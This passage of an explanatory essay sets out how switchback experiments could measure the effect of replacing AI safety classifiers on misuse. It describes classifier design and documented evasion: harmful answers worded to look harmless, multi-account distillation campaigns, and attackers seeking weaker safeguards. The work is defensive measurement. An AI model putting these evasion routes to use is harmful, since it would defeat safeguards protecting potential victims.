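# Switchback experiments for measuring how safety-classifier changes affect AI misuse

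## Safety classifiers and why their users cannot always be split at random

A switchback experiment measures the effect of a change by turning it on and off over time for a whole group at once. It suits changes that are hard to apply to some people while withholding them from others. Replacing a safety classifier may be such a change. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks the requests people send to an AI model, or the model's responses, and blocks or reroutes those it rates as dangerous. A developer that replaces its classifier wants to know whether misuse fell, meaning whether people now get less of the help that the developer's policy prohibits, such as working malware.

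Most online companies would answer a question like this by giving the new version to a random half of their users and comparing the two halves. That method can go wrong with safety classifiers, partly because of how the classifiers run and partly because of the people trying to get past them.

### How a safety classifier works

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get round the training, so a classifier serves as a second barrier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a classifier gives each request a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system can block the request or use a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model and returning that model's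 answer. Otherwise the original model answers as usual.

A classifier often cannot detect misuse from the request alone. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used one classifier for requests and another for responses, and the second scored each response in isolation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past this by having the model word a harmful answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Their replacement scores the response together with the request while the model is still writing. To reduce computation, they later added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger, more accurate one, which is the only one that can block.

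A safety classifier can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 in every million conversations contain a misuse attempt, and that a classifier flags 0.1 percent of the harmless conversations and misses 20 percent of the misuse attempts. For every million conversations, it will stop 80 attempts, let 20 through and block about 1,000 harmless conversations. Lowering the threshold for flagging might cut the missed attempts from 20 to 10 but raise the wrongful blocks from 1,000 to 2,000. This trade-off is especially difficult in cybersecurity, because a request to attack a system can look almost the same as a request to defend one. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, and gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic.

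The simplest change a developer can make to a classifier is to move its threshold, which always reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In a 2026 post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. Widening the band produces more false positives.

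A retrained or redesigned classifier can reduce both errors at once. Cunningham and colleagues set their old and new designs to each refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then paid people to attack both. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, which is about half the rate. The new design's rate is based on only two weaknesses, and the two classifiers were guarding different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. A later version flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic in a silent trial, compared with the 0.38 percent that the 2025 system had refused. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much misuse real users completed under either version, because paid testers are a different population and the flag rate includes false positives, which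 may be most of the flags.

A developer can also change a classifier's scope. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign uses. Dual-use work can serve both attackers and defenders. Anthropic says that the classifiers may change with experience. Widening the scope catches requests that used to pass but produces more false positives among similar, harmless requests, while narrowing it has the opposite effects.

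Sending flagged requests to a weaker fallback model instead of blocking them doesn't change the classifier's scores, but it does change the consequences of each error. A wrongly flagged user gets a weaker answer instead of none, so the developer can accept a lower threshold. A correctly flagged attacker also gets an answer, and whether it provides prohibited help depends on the fallback model's capabilities and safeguards. Users can often see that a fallback has happened. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and model copying are visible to the user, while a further safeguard against using Claude to develop competing models is not.

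### The ordinary test and what it assumes

The standard online experiment is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns each user to version A or version B and compares the average outcomes. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025) call it the gold standard in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*. Its logic is easiest to see through potential outcomes, the results each user would produce under each version. The following example counts the prohibited answers that each of two invented users obtains in a week.

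| | With the old classifier | With the new classifier | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average effect is −1 per user. Nobody can observe it directly, because each user has only one of the two versions in any week. So the developer tosses a coin to decide who gets the new classifier. If Ana gets it and Ben keeps the old one, the comparison is 1 against 1 and the change seems to have no effect. If Ben gets it and Ana keeps the old one, the comparison is 1 against 3 and the effect seems to be −2. Both answers are wrong, but they are equally likely and their average is −1, the true effect. With many thousands of users instead of two, the chance differences between the groups mostly cancel out, and a single test gives an estimate close to the true effect.

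All of this assumes that the numbers in Ana's row stay the same whichever version Ben has. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Missault and colleagues rely on it for all their results, applying it to items in a shop instead of users, but they acknowledge that it often fails in practice, including in tests that assign users.

As an example of such a failure, suppose Ana and Ben are two accounts that belong to one person. She obtains four prohibited answers a week in total when both accounts have the old classifier, and two when both have the new one, so the true effect is −1 per account. In an A/B test, one account has each version. She notices which is more permissive and uses only that account, where she obtains all four answers. Whichever account gets the new classifier, the test reports an effect of −4 per account, four times the true effect, even though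 she obtains as many prohibited answers in total as she did before the test.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If she works out a wording on the account with the weaker classifier and it also passes the new one, the new classifier looks worse in the test than it would after a full launch, when nobody would have a weaker version to practise on. A developer that sees only the final difference cannot tell how much each bias contributed to it.

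### Accounts that are not people

The best evidence on how often one actor runs many accounts comes from the covert copying of models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. By Anthropic's count, the companies drew over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Labs like these bought access from resellers, who spread the traffic over Anthropic's API (the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to the model) and outside cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

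The practice continued. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes one campaign to Alibaba. At its peak, that campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts, and Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts in ten days.

Anthropic names these companies based on its own analysis of network addresses, payment methods and request metadata, supported in some cases by other firms that had seen the same actors. It also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. But the names hardly matter for the design of an experiment, because any operator with thousands of accounts spoils a user-level test.

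If a coin toss decides whether each new account gets the old or the new classifier, an operator with 20 accounts has about one chance in a million of getting the new one on all of them. Anyone who can replace a blocked account can keep opening new ones until one gets the weaker classifier. An analyst who treated 24,000 accounts as independent users would also report a far too narrow margin of error, because three companies were making the decisions for all of them.

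The opposite problem occurs when many people share one account. A firm that builds an app on a model typically sends all its customers' requests under a single API key, the code that identifies the account. Attackers also use keys stolen from legitimate companies, so an honest customer and an attacker can appear as one user. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's model. Assigning a shared key to the new classifier assigns everyone who uses it, and a count of misuse per key combines their behaviour.

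One option is to group accounts by operator and randomise operators instead of individual accounts. Anthropic already tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one, and it can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new defences had cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same measures, says the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

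This reply works for networks whose accounts the developer has already linked. The developer must link accounts before assigning them in an experiment, but much of the misuse the experiment is meant to measure will come from accounts that nobody has linked yet. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

A better objection is that model copying is an unusual kind of misuse because it needs millions of answers, and therefore thousands of accounts. Someone who wants help with a single attack may need only one. The September report also describes other multi-account operations, including a business that used Claude to run fake personas on dating apps through what Anthropic calls a fleet of throwaway organisations. Still, the evidence that misusers spread their activity across accounts is strong for organised misuse at scale and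 thin for lone individuals, so a developer should expect the damage to an A/B test to depend on the type of harm.

### Users who compare versions

A user with two accounts harms a test mainly if they notice that the accounts behave differently. Some attackers look for such differences. One lab in Anthropic's September report sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the few techniques that worked. Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable 5's cyber capabilities and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

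That comparison was between whole models, whose differences are large and public. Two versions of one classifier may disagree on only a small fraction of requests, and an attacker who is blocked on one account and served on another could easily attribute the difference to a change of wording. A short test of a small threshold change could well finish before anyone noticed. The risk that attackers notice grows with the length of the test and the visibility of the intervention. It also grows with the size of the change, which is unfortunate because large changes are the easiest to measure. An attacker who sees a block or an announced fallback knows at once that the classifier flagged the request.

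### Where the classifier runs, and who gets the weaker one

Some classifiers are part of the system that serves the model. The kind that needs the least compute, called a probe, is a small program that takes the model's internal activations as input, so it has to run wherever the model runs. Kramár and colleagues built such probes for Gemini, and Cunningham and colleagues use one as the first stage of their system. If a developer installs a classifier separately at each endpoint (a network address that accepts requests) or on each partner's cloud platform, the version that checks a request depends on where the request arrives, and the same user may send requests to several endpoints in a day.

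A developer can often get around this engineering obstacle. Probes take almost no compute to run, so one server could compute both scores for every request and look up the user's assignment to decide which score counts. The obstacle is harder to get around when the two versions require different copies of the served model, or when another company operates the platform and would have to pass the assignment through its own systems.

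The last reason is that a developer that believes the new classifier is better may not want to leave half its users on the old one, especially when the potential harm is a biological weapon. Missault and colleagues describe a similar problem in commerce, where an online shop cannot test prices user by user because charging two customers different prices at the same time could amount to price discrimination. Legitimate customers of an AI developer could also complain of unequal treatment if the classifier blocked one security firm's daily work but allowed its competitor's.

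This is the least convincing of the reasons. A safety classifier mostly protects outsiders whom an attacker would target, and they are no safer if the developer exposes everyone to the old classifier on alternate days than if it exposes half the users every day. If the developer does not know which version is better, keeping some users on the old one deprives nobody of a known benefit. Companies also already treat accounts differently. The October measures include stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning, and a ban on editing earlier parts of a conversation that applies only to API accounts created after 31 August 2026. Those differences depend on conduct or a date, which is easier to defend to a customer than random assignment, but they show that uniform treatment is a preference a developer can set aside.

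Some classifier changes, like many other product changes, can be tested on randomly chosen users without these problems. If a service ties each account to a verified person and the harm is mild, such as insulting messages, few people will open a second account to get around a block, and a user-level test is the better choice. It compares users at the same time, so a news event or a new model release affects both groups alike, and it has far more units to average over than designs that assign whole regions or products.

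A user-level test is also a good way to measure false positives, even for the most dangerous categories. A student whose chemistry homework sets off the classifier has one account and no reason to look for a more permissive one, and her result does not depend on what the classifier does to anyone else. A developer could reasonably run a user-level test to learn how many such students a new classifier blocks, and use a design that randomises groups of traffic to learn whether organised misuse fell.

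## The switchback design and the effect it estimates

To run a switchback experiment on a safety classifier, a developer divides its traffic into groups called clusters and time into periods, such as days. It then chooses one classifier version for each cluster-period, meaning all of one cluster's traffic during one period. The treatment is the new classifier, and the control is whatever the developer compares it with, normally the old one. Each cluster switches back and forth between the two, and the developer records an outcome for every cluster-period. The natural outcome is the misuse rate, which is the number of misuse attempts that obtain the prohibited help per 100,000 conversations.

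The following invented misuse rates come from two regions over four days.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | New: 8 | Old: 11 | Old: 10 | New: 7 |
| Region B | Old: 6 | New: 4 | Old: 5 | New: 3 |

The rate averages 5.5 under the new classifier and 8 under the old one, so the simplest estimate is that the new classifier lowers misuse by 2.5 per 100,000 conversations. Region A has about twice as much misuse as Region B, but this does not distort the comparison because each region spent two days on each version. Everyone in a region has the same version on any given day, so someone with 20 accounts in Region A cannot switch between them to find a more permissive classifier, as they could in an A/B test.

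### From dairy cows to food delivery

Experiments that vary a treatment over time began in agriculture. Missault and colleagues trace them back to crop trials that Lawes and Gilbert reported in 1864. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) cites work on switchbacks by Brandt in 1938 and by Cochran and colleagues in 1941. The early subjects were dairy cows. Some cows give far more milk than others, so a trial that fed one ration to half the herd and another to the rest would need many animals. If each cow eats both rations in turn, the researcher can compare her yields on the two. But a cow's yield falls in the months after calving, which makes the second ration look worse, so some cows should get the rations in the opposite order.

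A cow's milk this month may also depend on what she ate last month, an effect called carryover. Missault and colleagues credit Cochran with the first formal discussion of it, in 1939. The 1941 design could estimate both the carryover and the direct effect of each treatment. In such a balanced design, every treatment occurs equally often in each period and for each animal, and follows every other treatment equally often.

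Technology companies adopted switchbacks because their users affect one another. *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash* (Kastelman and Ramesh, 2018) describes the problem at a food-delivery company. When DoorDash has too few couriers for its orders, it raises the delivery fee so that some customers order later and more couriers choose to work. Suppose that raising the fee for everyone cuts the average delivery from 60 minutes to 40. If an A/B test raises it for only half the customers, deliveries might take 50 minutes for both halves, because the same couriers serve everyone. The test would then find no effect on delivery times, when the true effect is a 20-minute reduction.

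Comparing the weeks before and after a launch was no better, because promotions and weather also change delivery times. So DoorDash switched whole regions between versions, choosing a version at random for each region in each time window. It typically used roughly city-sized regions and 30-minute windows. The analysts treated each region-window as one observation, however many deliveries it contained.

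Smaller regions and shorter windows give more observations, but they also make it easier for one version to affect the other's results. Kastelman and Ramesh give the example of an algorithm that looks faster than it is because it avoids long deliveries and leaves them for the next control window. To catch this, DoorDash checked that each version was handling its expected share of deliveries, and restarted with larger units if analysts saw signs of bias. An AI developer would learn less from that check, because misuse attempts are such a small fraction of conversations that all of them could move into the control periods without visibly changing the totals.

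No AI developer seems to have published a switchback experiment on a safety classifier. The closest example is a programming tutorial from June 2026, freeCodeCamp's *Product Experimentation for LLM Platforms*, which tests a feature that sends each request to either a fast standard model or a more capable premium one. In an A/B test, users with the feature would take up premium capacity and leave less for everyone else, so the tutorial turns the feature on and off for the whole platform. Its code generates 50,000 synthetic sessions, spreads them over 48 time slots and adds an effect of known size. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it provides no evidence about how real users respond to switching, and the simulated users don't try to evade a classifier.

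### Three designs that look similar

The table shows which version each of two clusters would have in each of four periods under a switchback and under two other designs that also assign whole clusters.

| Design | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel cluster trial | new, new, new, new | old, old, old, old |
| One-way staggered rollout | old, new, new, new | old, old, old, new |
| Switchback | new, old, old, new | old, new, old, new |

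In a parallel cluster trial, each cluster keeps one version throughout, so attackers have time to adapt to it, as they would after a real launch. But with few clusters, the developer cannot separate the classifier's effect from existing differences between the clusters. If Region A in the invented example had kept the old classifier and Region B had used the new one, their misuse rates would have been 10.5 and 3.5, and the new classifier would have seemed to lower the rate by 7 instead of 2.5.

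A staggered rollout moves the clusters to the new version on different dates and never moves them back. Cautious companies already release software this way, and no cluster loses a protection it has gained. But the data on the old version come mostly from early periods and the data on the new version mostly from late ones, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the analysis removes any trend in misuse.

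A switchback more closely resembles a medical crossover trial, in which each patient takes both treatments in random order, usually with a gap in between so that the first drug can leave the body. The same patients take part throughout, and they often switch only once. In a switchback of a classifier, whole populations would switch many times, and some of the people in each cluster would change between periods. A gap with neither classifier would leave the model unprotected, so the developer can instead discard the observations just after each switch, which is known as a burn-in.

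### The effect that a launch decision needs

A developer that is choosing a classifier is deciding what to run everywhere from now on. The quantity it needs is the global average treatment effect: the average outcome with the new classifier everywhere all the time, minus the average outcome with the old one everywhere all the time. For N clusters and S periods, the formula is

τ = (1 / NS) × Σₙ Σₛ [ Yₙₛ(all new) − Yₙₛ(all old) ]

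Here Yₙₛ(all new) is the misuse rate that cluster n would have in period s if every cluster had the new classifier in every period, and Yₙₛ(all old) is the rate it would have if every cluster always had the old one. The formula averages the difference between these rates over all cluster-periods. Missault and colleagues define their target this way. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, use a single-cluster version and describe it as the effect of permanently deploying a policy.

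Nobody observes either of these two worlds during the experiment, because some cluster-periods always have the other version. A developer could easily estimate the wrong quantity, the effect of using the new classifier for one isolated period. Suppose the misuse rate under the old classifier is steady at 8. On the first day of the new one, the attackers' usual wordings fail and the rate drops to 3, but within a month they have found other wordings and the rate settles at 7. The effect of a single day is −5, while the lasting effect is close to −1. The one-day reduction can also be smaller than the lasting one, if attackers give up only after weeks of failure.

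The routing tutorial has an example of this confusion. Its simulated feature raises task completion by 6 percentage points in any slot where it is on, and by a further 3 points in the next slot. If the feature were always on, every slot after the first would get both increases, so the global effect is 9 points. The tutorial, however, treats 6 points as the true effect. It therefore treats the 6.9 points from its simple comparison as too high, and its regression lowers the estimate to 6.1. Six points is the correct effect within one slot, but for a decision about a permanent launch, 6, 6.9 and 6.1 are all too low, and the regression makes the estimate worse.

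The formula also gives every cluster-period the same weight. In the invented example, the effect is −3 in Region A and −2 in Region B, for an average of −2.5. If Region A had ten times as many conversations, the average weighted by conversations would be −2.9. A developer that cares about total completed misuse should use the weighted average. Kastelman and Ramesh used the simple average, and noted that a persistent gap between the simple and weighted averages means the change affects busy units differently from quiet ones.

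### Six premises

A developer must rely on six premises to conclude from a table of misuse rates that a new classifier would reduce misuse everywhere.

1. The developer measures the outcome in the same way under both versions.
2. The assignment of versions is unrelated to what the misuse rate would have been anyway.
3. The analysis can remove changes over time that all the clusters share.
4. There is no carryover, so an earlier assignment does not affect a later outcome.
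5. There is no anticipation, so a future assignment does not affect the present outcome.
6. There is no interference, so one cluster's assignment does not affect another cluster's outcome.

Measuring misuse depends on the grader, the person or model that labels sampled conversations as misuse or not. If the grader reads only conversations the classifier flagged, measured misuse will rise when the classifier flags more, even if nothing else has changed.

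The developer can make the second premise true by assigning versions with a coin toss and keeping to the result. Engineers will be most tempted to override the assignment during an attack. If they turn on the new classifier whenever they see misuse rising, the treatment periods will contain the worst days, and the new classifier will look worse than it is.

Changes over time that affect all regions can distort the estimate even when the assignment is random. In the invented example, both regions happened to have the old classifier on day 3 and the new one on day 4. If misuse fell everywhere on day 4 because the police had arrested a large reseller of accounts, the fall would look like an effect of the classifier. Such coincidences cancel out over many experiments, but the developer is running only one. If the clusters have different versions in some periods, a regression with a constant for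 each period can remove a change that affects all clusters equally, but not a change that affects only one cluster.

The last three premises each limit how many assignments can affect an outcome. Two regions over four days make eight cluster-periods, so with two classifier versions there are 2⁸, or 256, possible schedules. In principle, Region A could have a different misuse rate on day 3 under each of them. If there is no interference, only Region A's own four assignments matter, which leaves 16 possibilities. If there is also no anticipation, its day 4 assignment is irrelevant, which leaves 8. If there is also no carryover, its assignments on days 1 and 2 are irrelevant, which leaves two possible rates, one with the new classifier on day 3 and one with the old.

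Those are also the rates Region A would have on day 3 if everyone always had the new classifier or everyone always had the old one. Each observed rate is therefore one of the two numbers in the formula for that cluster-period. Without the last three premises, a treated day in the middle of an experiment may not resemble a day after a full launch.

Statisticians have found ways to work with weaker premises. Missault and colleagues and Bojinov and colleagues both allow carryover if it ends within a known number of periods. Bojinov and colleagues cite research finding that the effects of higher fares on a ride-hailing platform usually fade within one or two hours. They also argue that the design prevents anticipation, because passengers don't know the next hour's price. A safety classifier is a harder case because some of its users, unlike cows or passengers, try to defeat the treatment. They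 can remember what worked yesterday, look for a pattern in the schedule or move to another cluster, so whether the three premises hold depends partly on people who have reasons to break them.

### Where to draw the clusters

Missault and colleagues describe the usual remedy for interference as putting things that affect one another in the same cluster. A shop, for example, would group competing goods. An AI developer would have to group all the routes that one attacker might use, and none of the obvious groupings does this well.

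Regions are the closest equivalent to DoorDash's cities, which made good clusters because a courier cannot be in two of them at once. A user of an AI model, however, can route requests through a server in another country. Most ordinary users stay in one place, and a developer could define dozens of regions, so regions would suit a study of wrongful blocks. They would suit a study of misuse less well, because the people who misuse the model are the most likely to switch regions.

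Moving between cloud platforms takes more effort, because the attacker needs an account with another company. But the resellers that Anthropic described already spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and outside platforms. There are also only a few such platforms, and each partner would have to cooperate with the switching.

If the clusters are products, such as a chat app, a coding tool and the API, the developer controls them all, but there are again only a few, and one subscription may give access to several. Misuse also differs between products. Romance fraud may be common in one and malware in another, so a wave of attacks in the coding tool may have no counterpart in the chat app. That undermines the premise that clusters change together over time.

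Enterprise customers are far more numerous and have clearer boundaries, because an employee of one company can't normally use another's account. The routing tutorial describes randomising by customer as feasible when each customer has its own computing capacity. However, a few of the largest customers may account for most of the traffic, and companies that the developer has vetted may produce little misuse. A customer that runs a public app brings in users the developer has never vetted, and those users can move to a rival app that uses the same model.

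Penalties can also carry a classifier's effect into later periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk and penalises whole organisations. An organisation that repeatedly exceeds the high-risk threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. In a switchback with daily periods, flags from the new classifier could end a customer's access on a day assigned to the old one. The customer's misuse rate for that day would then reflect an earlier assignment or could not be measured.

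The developer can also treat its whole service as one cluster. Bojinov and colleagues developed their theory for this case, using the example of a ride-hailing company that switches an entire city. With a single cluster, attackers can't find another version within the service, although they can still go to another company's model. But the developer has no simultaneous comparison. If a new jailbreak spreads on a day with the new classifier, the developer has no cluster on the old classifier from which to estimate how much misuse would have risen anyway. It can average out such events only by switching many times at random.

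For organised misuse, one cluster or a few very large ones seem the better choice, even though they require a longer experiment. Someone with thousands of accounts can move between smaller clusters, and running the experiment for longer would not correct the resulting bias. Enterprise customers are more suitable clusters when the misuse occurs inside the customers' own applications and the people responsible have no easy alternative.

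### What to compare the new classifier with

The developer could compare the new classifier with no classifier, with the old version, or with a classifier that flags conversations without blocking them. Each comparison measures a different effect and exposes the public to a different amount of misuse.

In the invented service described earlier, 100 of every million conversations contain a misuse attempt. If the old classifier misses 20 of those 100 attempts, the new one misses 10, and the model itself refuses none, the misuse rate per 100,000 conversations is 10 with no classifier, 2 with the old one and 1 with the new one. An experiment that compares the new classifier with no classifier would find an effect of −9, which is the value of having the new classifier at all. That effect is much easier to detect than a difference of 1, but a developer that already has a working classifier needs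 to know the effect of replacing it, which is −1.

The harms differ by even more. If the service handles 10 million conversations a day and runs the control for half of a 28-day experiment, the control periods contain 140 million conversations. In those periods, 14,000 misuse attempts would succeed with no classifier and 2,800 with the old one, compared with 1,400 if the new classifier had been running.

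Flagging without blocking lets each conversation run to its end, so the grader can see whether the attempt would have succeeded. To an attacker, though, it is the same as having no classifier, unless the developer later bans accounts because of the flags. It is better to keep the old classifier blocking during the control periods while the new one silently scores the same conversations. The public then has the same protection as before the experiment, and the developer has the new classifier's scores for every period. Companies already run classifiers silently, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they measured how much real traffic their later version would flag.

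### Whether a developer may run the weaker version

Even with the old classifier as control, the developer would repeatedly return to a version it probably believes is worse. Companies' own safety policies do not clearly forbid this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. These policies commonly set capability thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks and need new safeguards, so the protection they require depends on what the model can do.

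A 2025 Anthropic report, for example, assessed the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse by a standard that required measures to "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. In a July 2026 summary, it describes safeguards in proportion to the identified risks and says that it regularly updates its classifiers in response to how people use the models. This wording sets a level of protection and doesn't require the best available version at every moment, so an old classifier that still reaches that level could serve as the control. Turning the classifier off for weapons requests would be very hard to reconcile with the 2025 standard, as would going back to an old version that the developer is replacing because attackers have learned to get past it.

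The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the code's safety rules for the most advanced models. Developers that sign the code may offer a model only if they judge its systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models, to be acceptable. That judgement must include a safety margin for uncertainties, such as whether people will circumvent the safeguards. The safeguards must also be robust enough under adversarial pressure. A signatory could therefore run the old classifier only if the risks would be acceptable with it in place.

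Other parts of the chapter are more favourable to an experiment. Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work, which is the purpose of a switchback. They must also report which versions of a model are in use and how the safeguards differ between them, so the drafters evidently expected some versions to have different safeguards. However, under the chapter, appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art, which would count against the old classifier once the developer had good evidence that the new one was better. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission begins enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

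California's SB 53 gives some company policies legal force. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its frontier models and comply with it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. Civil penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. But as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Whether a switchback would break the law therefore depends largely on what the developer has promised. If the developer has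 committed in its framework to screening all traffic with a particular classifier, replacing that classifier every other day would violate the framework. If it has promised only a level of protection and disclosed that it tests its safeguards in use, the experiment could comply.

The developer would not have to reveal the schedule to attackers. SB 53 allows redactions that protect public safety or the developer's cybersecurity, as long as the developer describes and justifies them and keeps the full text for five years.

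The law's reach is also limited. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most fraud and much ordinary malware would fall below that threshold. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. An experiment on one of those models could fall outside the framework duty, unless the company's own framework covers more than the law requires.

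The rules leave room for an experiment, and the best reason to run one is that the developer may be wrong about which classifier is better. Paid testers can find weaknesses in a new version, but they cannot show how real attackers will respond to it over several weeks. In the invented service, if the new classifier is better, the four-week experiment allows 1,400 more completed attempts than an immediate launch would. But if the new classifier is worse and misses 30 attempts per million conversations instead of 10, an immediate launch would add 100 completed attempts a day compared with keeping the old version, and would reach 1,400 in two weeks. If the new version is better but the developer would otherwise keep the old one everywhere for four weeks while the staff debate the launch, the experiment prevents 1,400 completed attempts.

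One objection to switchback experiments is that, unlike patients in a crossover trial, the future victims of a cyberattack have not agreed to take part. The calculation above also counts every completed attempt equally, but a single success with a biological weapon could do more harm than all the others combined. Such attempts are presumably so rare that developers would learn almost nothing about them from a switchback. A developer should therefore not switch protections against the most severe harms at all, because the experiment carries the most risk and provides the least information there.

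The developer could instead keep its classifier for biological and chemical weapons fixed and switch only the one for fraud or common malware, where attempts are more frequent and each does less damage. Or it could run both the old and new versions during the treatment periods and block whatever either flags. Protection would then never fall below its level before the experiment, apart from any help attackers gain from the switching itself. But the developer would measure the effect of adding the new classifier to the old one rather than replacing it, and would block more harmless requests.

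## What a misuse rate counts, and how a new classifier changes the count

The first of the six premises is that the developer measures the outcome the same way under both versions. A developer can easily violate this premise by accident, because much of its data on misuse comes from the classifier. If it replaces the classifier and keeps counting what the classifier flags, it changes the treatment and the measuring instrument at the same time.

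### Attempts, blocks, completed misuse and harm

"Misuse" can refer to several counts. A misuse attempt is a request for help that the developer's policy prohibits, whether or not it succeeds. A blocked attempt is one that the classifier stops. Completed misuse is an attempt that obtains the prohibited help. Harm is the damage that follows in the world, such as someone losing money to a scam. The following invented figures, for a classifier that screens for fraud, show how differently these counts can move.

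| Per 100,000 conversations | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | 60 | 72 |
| Blocked attempts | 40 | 60 |
| Completed misuse | 20 | 12 |
| People defrauded | 3 | 3 |

In this example, the new classifier blocks 50 percent more attempts, and completed misuse falls by 40 percent. Attempts rise because some of the people it blocks try again. The number of victims doesn't change because the people who give up are dabblers who would never have sent a scam message, while the professionals keep trying until they get through. Someone who saw only the blocked attempts might conclude that misuse had risen by 50 percent.

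The developer ultimately cares about harm, but a switchback can hardly measure it. In its September threat report, Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. To do this, it looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation, which requires investigating each case in detail and judging what the attacker would have done otherwise. The harm may also come weeks after the conversation, by which time the classifier has switched several times, and often nobody can trace it to a particular day's traffic.

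Completed misuse is a better outcome for the experiment to measure, because it happens while a known version of the classifier is running and is closer to harm than a blocked attempt. A developer can make the measure reflect harm more closely by giving serious cases more weight, as long as it sets the weights before seeing any results.

To count completed misuse, the developer needs to see exactly what each user received. Subtracting blocks from attempts doesn't work, because a user may get prohibited help even when the classifier intervenes. If a fallback model provides that help, the attempt has succeeded even though the classifier caught it. A classifier that scores a response while the model is writing may also step in after the user has already received half of a working program.

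### Why a separate grader has to do the counting

Most completed misuse consists of attempts the classifier missed, so its flags leave out most of what the developer wants to count. The flags also include harmless conversations caught by mistake.

Counts of enforcement actions have a similar problem. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and, by its own later count, 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. Misuse may have risen, but more users, better detection or operators opening new accounts after each ban would also raise the number. The bans cover other violations too, such as using Claude from an unsupported region, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them on appeal.

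The developer therefore needs a grader that is separate from the classifier under test and reads a random sample of all traffic, drawn the same way under both versions. The developer should also keep the grader fixed throughout. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI applied the same grading procedure before and after each model's release.

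The grader should not know which classifier was running. A person who expects the new version to be better may judge borderline cases in its favor, and a model may respond to irrelevant cues, such as the wording of a block message. The developer can hide dates and version names, and replace every block message with the same neutral marker, though a response that stops mid-sentence still suggests that a classifier intervened. Grading the conversations in random order, instead of day by day, keeps any gradual shift in the grader's standards from affecting some periods more than others.

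The classifier should also not have been trained on data from the grader. Developers often use a fast classifier that can block misuse and a slower monitor that examines conversations afterwards. In an October 2024 plan on its Responsible Scaling Policy page, Anthropic (2026) intended to update its blocking classifiers regularly with data from this kind of monitor. A classifier trained that way becomes good at stopping the misuse that the monitor detects. The misuse that still gets through is disproportionately misuse that the monitor also misses, so a developer that used its existing monitor as the grader would overestimate the improvement.

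### What to divide by

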